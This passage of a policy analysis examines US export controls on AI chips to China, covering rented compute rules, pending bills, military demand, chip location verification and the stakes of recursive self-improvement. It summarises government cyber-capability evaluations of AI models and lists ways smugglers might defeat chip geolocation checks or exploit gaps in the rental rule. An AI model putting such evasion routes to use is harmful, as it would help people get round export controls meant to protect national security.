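Chinese labs might also have fewer chips because they have less money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can buy chips with money from their other businesses, and in early 2025 they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. A company also needs chips to serve customers before it can earn much revenue. Lack of money probably explains a good part of the gap for startups but little of it for the three larger companies.

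Qian also dismisses electricity as an explanation, at least for the short term. China generates about twice as much as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips, but it can't use the surplus for AI without more chips and memory.

None of this measures the controls' effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 and help its labs close the gap. The projection is reasonable, but it assumes that compute is what holds the labs back.

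The next year may help separate the effects of lost compute from those of distillation. The November rule could cut Chinese developers off from much of their rented compute, depending on which licenses BIS grants, while American companies are improving their defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the defenses should slow updates to existing models first, because they affect post-training, while the loss of compute should delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Developers also differ in how much compute they stand to lose. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind in 2027 while developers with chips in China keep their pace, lost compute is the likelier cause. If nearly all of them slow down, the limits on distillation probably mattered more.

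The delays reported so far can't show whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. One source blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on defenses against distillation, and existing rental deals can continue until February 17, 2027 while providers apply for licenses. Tom's Hardware's estimate that the gap could reach nine months therefore reflects new American models and the fight over distillation more than the rule, which was only eight days old.

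### Can the controls reach the Chinese military?

Public records contain only scattered signs of state and military demand for restricted chips. C4ADS traced 56 chips to Chinese universities and research institutes. The Carnegie Endowment found state-linked organizations looking for restricted technology in foreign clouds, and universities appeared in procurement documents that Reuters examined. The closest link in the American smuggling cases is the allegation that Greg Lui sold servers to the Chinese government, though not necessarily to the armed forces.

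These records show that some chips reached institutions that could do military work, but not that any restricted chip ended up in a weapon or a command system. They also understate the total, since the armed forces don't have to advertise sensitive purchases and can use civilian companies as buyers.

ChinaTalk's demand count puts government surveillance, "military-adjacent" applications and industrial systems in a single entry. Corvino estimated it at 45,000 H100e, but he was less sure of this figure than of any other and wrote that military AI use "leaves essentially no public trace". If his estimate is right, the whole category would be 1.6% of China's 2.8 million H100e. Even controls that removed 90% of China's compute, an extraordinary success by most tests, would leave 280,000 H100e, about six times what the category needs, and Beijing could decide who got them.

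Many military tasks need far less than that. Training DeepSeek's V3 would take 500 H800s less than eight months. A specialized model, such as one that finds ships in satellite images, might need 1% as much compute, which 100 H800s could provide in 12 days.

Running a model takes even fewer chips. Chinese labs publish the parameters of many of their best models, so the army can download them. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, fits into the memory of ten H100s. If each copy ran on two eight-chip servers, 300 chips could run 18 copies, each serving many analysts at once. In the Houston case alone, Alan Hao Hsu's network set out to buy about 7,000 chips.

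Huawei's chips would also be good enough for much of this work. Even if no Nvidia chips reached China, the armed forces could get priority for the 1.5 million chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. US licenses add to the difficulty because BIS approved the sale of 272,000 advanced chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Only a small part of those chips had arrived by the summer.

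The controls may still hold back the military indirectly, by limiting the quality of the models it can use. Hacking is the best-measured example. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that models with published parameters were four to seven months behind the best American ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute measured cybersecurity skills, as Clark (2026) made clear in *Import AI 465*, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the estimate as a finding about AI in general. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the same kind of skill.

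On the hardest tasks, the difference is larger than those delays suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could take control of the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. An army using K3 would be at a disadvantage against one using the best American models, but it could still break into a small, poorly defended network.

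Compute would matter more to a military that wanted to use AI on a large scale, for instance to run thousands of hacking agents day and night or to secretly train a leading model of its own. A chip shortage could force it to compete with Alibaba and ByteDance for supply. The best evidence that the controls work against the Chinese armed forces would be that they had delayed or shrunk an AI program for lack of chips.

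## What would tightening the controls involve, and what would it cost?

The United States tightened the controls sharply on November 19, 2026, when its rule on rented compute took effect, and Congress may soon add three laws on chips and chipmaking machines. Further steps would include enforcing these measures, ending licenses for the H200 and giving BIS more staff. Tightening would reduce sales, strain relations with Southeast Asia and possibly provoke Chinese retaliation. Whether it is worthwhile depends a good deal on how fast AI improves in the next few years.

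### A limit of about 750 H100s

A seller now needs a license to ship restricted chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the site gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. The same limit covers companies based in Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 is just under 758, so 758 H100s are enough to cross the line. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the figure for newer hardware too:

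| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2.6 million | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3.9 million | 4 |

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, with about 500 racks, would be more than 100 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice the limit every year without a license. WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low".

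A site with 757 H100s could train DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, based on the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. A run the size of Grok 3's, which took nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, would take more than 30 years. The limit allows Chinese companies to adapt models and serve a modest number of users from any one site abroad, but not to train a leading model there.

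Sellers must collect the results of the data center's checks on its customers. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the Chinese tenant. The rule also covers indirect use. A Singaporean software company that trains a model for Alibaba, or merely provides one to it, can bring a data center under the rule, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

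The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data center bought its servers lawfully and later signs a Chinese tenant above the limit, its operator needs a license, even though no chips have moved. Data centers that already had such tenants must hold a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving them, and filing an application by then is not enough. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, warns that operators who continue without a license could face fines, a cutoff of supplies or a place on the Entity List.

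BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", meaning tools that only rank, filter or suggest products or content. ByteDance could rent any number of chips to choose videos for TikTok users, as long as someone files a report with BIS. A chatbot that recommends shoes would not qualify, because it generates text. The same chips can run a recommender system or a chatbot, so BIS would have to see what is running on them to know whether the exemption is being abused.

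How strict the rule is in practice will depend on which licenses BIS grants. It will review applications case by case, the standard under which it approved nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips for China in about five months. Sympathetic officials could let most existing rentals continue without changing the rule.

### Five countries and the chip factories

BIS now requires a license to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and how closely that country works with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip rules.

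Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the license requirement if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, the product and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for one. The exemption may not last. President Trump has talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear what might come of this.

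The license requirement closes the easiest route in the American smuggling cases, which was for a front company in Malaysia or Thailand to buy servers without a license. It would not have stopped the Keelung network, which declared Japan as its destination, or Alan Hao Hsu, who told Lenovo he was buying for an American company.

The rule also gives foundries such as TSMC fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. If the designer is based in China, another country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or one of the five newly restricted countries, a transistor count is no longer enough, and the designer generally needs to be on a BIS list of approved or authorized companies. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips through a shell company in Singapore.

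Some of the burden falls on Israel, a close American partner. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Where the rule may leak

A company could get around a limit on each site by renting at many sites. BIS anticipated this by adding up the compute at "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The definition should work well for training. Matching ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would take 109 sites just under the limit, and if those sites trained one model together, they would clearly be linked.

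Running models is harder to police because each question can go to a different site. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 B200s from each of 20 unrelated providers, and its own software sends each user's question to the least busy site. It is not obvious that these sites count as linked.

The rule may have a simpler gap. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and AnJie Broad both find it unclear whether the compute of different Chinese customers must be combined. If BIS counts each customer separately, ten of them could each use 757 H100s in the same building, and a company could multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could settle this in the final version or in guidance.

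Hidden ownership is a harder problem. Operators have to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, but they also earn rent from customers who pass. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, suggests in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* that middlemen might lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. A shipment to a country outside the restricted groups needs no license unless the seller knows about the Chinese user, so much depends on whether the operator leasing to the middleman is honest and willing to investigate.

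The rule does not reach data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, according to SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). American authorities can at least inspect those sites and cut them off, but they may not learn who is renting unless Washington revives something like the customer checks it proposed in 2024.

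### Does BIS have the legal authority?

BIS has fairly strong legal authority over new shipments but weaker authority over chips already in place. The 2018 export control law covers exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with goods after they arrive. A ban on selling servers to a data center because it serves Alibaba is consistent with that practice.

A Malaysian company that bought its servers in 2025 and signs a Chinese tenant in 2027 is a harder case. BIS calls the new use a "transfer (in-country)", a term its regulations apply when, within a foreign country, an item changes hands or only its end use changes. WilmerHale thinks this may amount to regulating a service that non-Americans provide, which BIS had said for years its regulations did not cover. The firm also points out that the rule doesn't say which prohibition a license would lift for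 data centers facing the February deadline.

A court may never decide the question. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules, and a data center operator that depends on American chips has little reason to sue the agency that licenses them. The legal doubt still matters, because a company with lawyers and a long ByteDance contract might risk ignoring a rule in the hope that BIS would avoid a test case.

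The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt. It would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access itself where the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House has passed it, but it has not become law.

### What Congress is considering

Three other bills are much closer to passage. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3, 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The president must still sign this year's bill, and in November the administration commented on the measures without endorsing them.

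| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese use of data centers abroad | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make exported AI chips carry location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Match Act | Push allies to match US limits on chipmaking machines | Cleared for the defense bill |
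| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear power over rented compute | Passed by the House only |
| GAIN AI Act | Let US buyers order AI chips before Chinese ones | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |

Trump already says that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop him from changing his mind in a trade negotiation. As introduced in the House, the bill also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licenses by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The provision would therefore lead to earlier disclosure of licenses more often than it would block them.

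As reported, the bill's ban starts at Blackwell, so BIS could keep licensing the H200. Ending those licenses would be a separate decision, one that advocates of tightening consider very important. BIS's conditions let Nvidia ship up to half as many H200s to China as it sells to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at that cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. The baseline for that estimate must be narrow. The chips BIS had approved by May would add about 30% to ChinaTalk's count of all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent and smuggle.

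The usual argument for allowing H200 sales is that they take orders away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress considered the same argument about the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, and suggested that Beijing might be refusing weaker chips in order to be offered stronger ones, in which case selling the better chip would reward the tactic. The question matters less for now because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Refusing further sales would not affect the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly already in Hong Kong.

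Giving American buyers priority is a weaker control than it sounds, because it keeps chips out of China only while demand exceeds supply. During that time it costs Nvidia little, since the company can sell every chip it makes anyway. Nvidia still fought the GAIN AI Act, which contained such a rule. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang on December 3 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. The act's main idea survives as a condition on H200 licenses, under which exports may not delay an American customer's order.

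BIS would need more staff for almost any of this. On top of its investigations, it must now judge license applications for five more countries and for large rentals anywhere. If 200 more officers cost $250,000 each a year, the annual total would be $50 million, a tenth of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China through Super Micro's front company in a few weeks of 2025. More staff would not help if their own leadership limited whom they could call, as reportedly happened to investigators in the Megaspeed case.

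### Tools from the Netherlands and Japan

The Match Act would restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies and, if that failed, impose the restrictions on foreign companies directly. The main targets are the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a good deal to lose by agreeing to the restrictions.

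Negotiators softened a provision that would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version requires them to get US permission instead. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so ending service could reduce output at factories China has already equipped, whereas a ban on sales affects only factories it has yet to build.

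### How a chip could prove where it is

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. One well-known approach relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time that has passed. If the round trip takes time t and signals can travel no faster than speed v, then

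distance ≤ v × t / 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a signal's round trip allows at most 150 kilometers of distance, or about 100 in optical fiber, where light is about a third slower. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 kilometers of the landmark. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a chip there could not answer in less than 13 milliseconds.

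A smuggler can't make the signal arrive sooner. A decoy in Johor could forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen, but the detour would take too long, and the decoy can't sign the number without the key. Dummy servers with borrowed serial numbers, like those that allegedly fooled inspectors checking Super Micro's customer, would fail the test immediately.

The method can show that a chip is near a landmark, but it can't show that a chip is in China, because a slow response may come from a smuggled chip or from one in its permitted location on a bad network. It is also harder to use near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark within about a millisecond for the method to show that it isn't in China, and ordinary networks are often too slow for that.

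Smugglers could also switch the chips off or disconnect them from the internet, and the check couldn't distinguish these from chips stored in a warehouse, which don't respond either. The government could send an inspector when a chip doesn't respond, but the agency responsible is short-staffed. Or it could require chips to stop working unless they check in. That would be far more effective, but it would create a remote off switch that hackers might find and foreign customers would resent. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat the check, though that takes skill and may have to be repeated for every chip. The check also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in a permitted location, because it verifies only where the chip is.

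The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Townhall, has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection lost some force on November 30, when Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to install software that can track the location of its processors for US government audits. A customer might still disable the software. But if thousands of chips at one company stopped reporting their locations at the same time, BIS would know where to look, as it did not with the servers in the Super Micro case.

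### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how much difference tightening would make. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies go on renting, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress shut off remote access and smuggling and cancel the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have:

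| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The ratio of 12 looks plausible, but it is better treated as a ceiling. According to Institute for Progress figures in Mint, rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Rhodium projects a ratio of 6 for 2027 without enforcement. Removing both sources would raise that to about 11, and ending H200 sales could account for the rest. But this assumes that enforcement succeeds completely. Chips already in China will also keep working, so the smuggled share would shrink only gradually as newer chips outnumbered them.

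The definition makes the transactional path look slightly better for the United States than it is, because a chip in Virginia that Alibaba rents would count both as compute installed in the United States and as compute available to a Chinese firm.

Under the delay formula used earlier, a lab with 1/k of its rival's compute falls behind by ln(k) / ln(7.5) years. In 2027, the difference between ratios of 7 and 12 is therefore roughly three months of delay. In 2030, enforcement would add about seven months if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and three if it grows fast. Individual labs would see much larger effects, as Moonshot expects to, because they differ so much in how many chips they rent.

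By 2030, how fast China produces its own chips will matter more than anything Washington does about rentals. The Match Act could therefore be more important in the long run than the November rule, which gets more attention.

The backfire argument is that enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking grow fast, while the transactional path keeps it slow. If that is right, the table implies that the United States would have 5 times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, but a larger lead in the years before under enforcement. On Rhodium's numbers, tightening does worse than the transactional path only if it speeds up Chinese production by more than the gap between the two growth paths, or if the costs outside the table are large.

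Rhodium expects neither scenario, because it thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House will keep the administration from committing to either.

### Who would pay?

Nvidia would lose some revenue, but less than its Chinese sales suggest, because it can sell the same chips to someone else as long as demand elsewhere exceeds supply. Makers of chipmaking tools have fewer alternatives, because China has been among their biggest customers.

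Server makers, data center operators and their lenders are more exposed. Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put related loans on hold. Nanos and colleagues value the affected trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's advice to lenders, warns that license problems can delay projects, cut the rent that repays the loans and reduce the value of the chips that secure them.

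Malaysia and its neighbors have reason to complain. They built data centers for a business that American lawyers had generally thought legal, and Washington then gave it 90 days. The exemption for American companies also puts local ones at a disadvantage in their own market. Objections from partner countries helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule, and the United States needs the same governments to inspect warehouses and seize shipments. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes the assumption in Washington that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology.

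Former congressman Todd Tiahrt, writing in Townhall, fears that customers who tire of American conditions will buy elsewhere, as satellite buyers did after 1998. Those buyers could turn to European suppliers, but a Malaysian data center's main alternative to Nvidia would be Huawei, which can't meet demand in China. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300 in 2026, or between 1% and 2% of Nvidia's 6.89 million. The risk of losing customers is real but some years off, and it will grow if Huawei solves its memory problem.

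China could probably retaliate most effectively by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. Beijing suspended its export limits on them in return for the US suspending the Affiliates Rule, but the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. The license deadline for data centers follows 38 days later, so the two sides will be negotiating the truce just as Chinese companies find out which rentals they may keep. Chinese negotiators may well ask for generous licensing in return for continued supplies. Trump's government issued the new rule days before he left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the truce was still in place in early December.

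Tightening would also speed up China's move to its own chips, but their market share is a misleading measure of that move. According to Mint, the bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers' share of the country's AI processor supply could rise from 40% in 2025 to almost 90% in 2028. That could happen even if Chinese output didn't grow. If Chinese companies made 40 chips and the country imported 60, and imports then fell to about 4, the domestic share would be about 90%, but China would have less than half as many new chips as before. Chinese output will certainly grow, but we can't tell by how much from the percentage.

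Companies' actions are better evidence. Alibaba plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, and Tencent is expected to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. These companies can afford the change because their other businesses make money. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not profitable and need new models to attract investors. "Without cash-generating businesses to fall back on, stalling out is an existential risk," Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar told Mint. If several of them failed, Chinese AI would be concentrated in a few giants with state support, and developers elsewhere might lose some of the best freely available models.

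Rented compute supplies about a fifth of what Chinese technology companies use, and the share could reach a third in 2027 as new data centers open, according to Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Cutting off access to it in 2028 would hurt China more than doing so in 2026, but by then Chinese labs would have trained another generation or two of models on the rented chips.

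### Does AI that builds AI change the stakes?

Many supporters of tightening, including Anthropic, think a lead of even a few months could justify these costs. They think it could be decisive because AI is starting to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rhodium treats RSI as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, but "full" RSI, in which models build the next generation without human help, is not yet possible, though it may be close.

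Suppose, for illustration, that the best American lab is seven months ahead of its Chinese rival, and that AI makes research ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level. In the seven months before the rival reaches that level, the American lab would make 70 months of progress at the old pace. The three extra months of lead that enforcement might add in 2027 would then give it another 30 months of progress. If research never speeds up like that, the extra lead would add only three months of progress.

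The example favors the leader because it assumes research can continue at ten times the pace for months. Progress might slow as the easier improvements run out, or because experiments still take time however many AI researchers are planning them. The rival would also speed up once it reached the same level, so it would still be seven months behind in calendar time. The leader's advantage lasts only if the leader uses it to do something the rival can't undo, such as building much stronger cyber defenses or pulling far ahead economically. The rival also might not have to repeat all the work if it can copy the leader's models through distillation or theft.

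Compute would probably matter more with RSI, because automated researchers need chips to think and to run experiments. This makes the ratio in Rhodium's table a better guide to the race than it would be if human talent were the main constraint. It also fits the view in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors.

When the effects of tightening arrive may matter as much as how large they are. Most of the benefits come early, since losing rented chips hurts China most in 2027, while the main long-term drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, would arrive around 2030 or later. Someone who expects full RSI in 2027 or 2028 should therefore favor tightening even if it eventually backfires. Someone who expects AI to advance steadily into the 2030s should care less about rentals and more about chipmaking machines, and should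 give full weight to lost goodwill and lost customers. Jensen Huang calls RSI another step in the normal course of AI development, so his opposition to most of the controls is consistent with his view of AI.

Anthropic has another reason for wanting tighter controls. It favors speed limits on developing the most advanced AI, and argues that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. With a seven-month lead, American labs could take at most seven months for extra safety work before a Chinese lab caught up. Each additional month of lead would allow another month of that work, but the export rules would not require labs to use the time that way. Tighter controls could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits while it believes Washington is using them to keep China behind.

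Belief in a decisive lead would increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of tightening. If Chinese leaders also came to think that whoever reached full RSI first would stay ahead for good, they would have reason to respond to a compute blockade with far more than limits on rare earths. Rhodium expects the geopolitical stakes to rise as full RSI approaches, and thinks advocates of tight controls and advocates of sales are both understating the drawbacks of their preferred policies.
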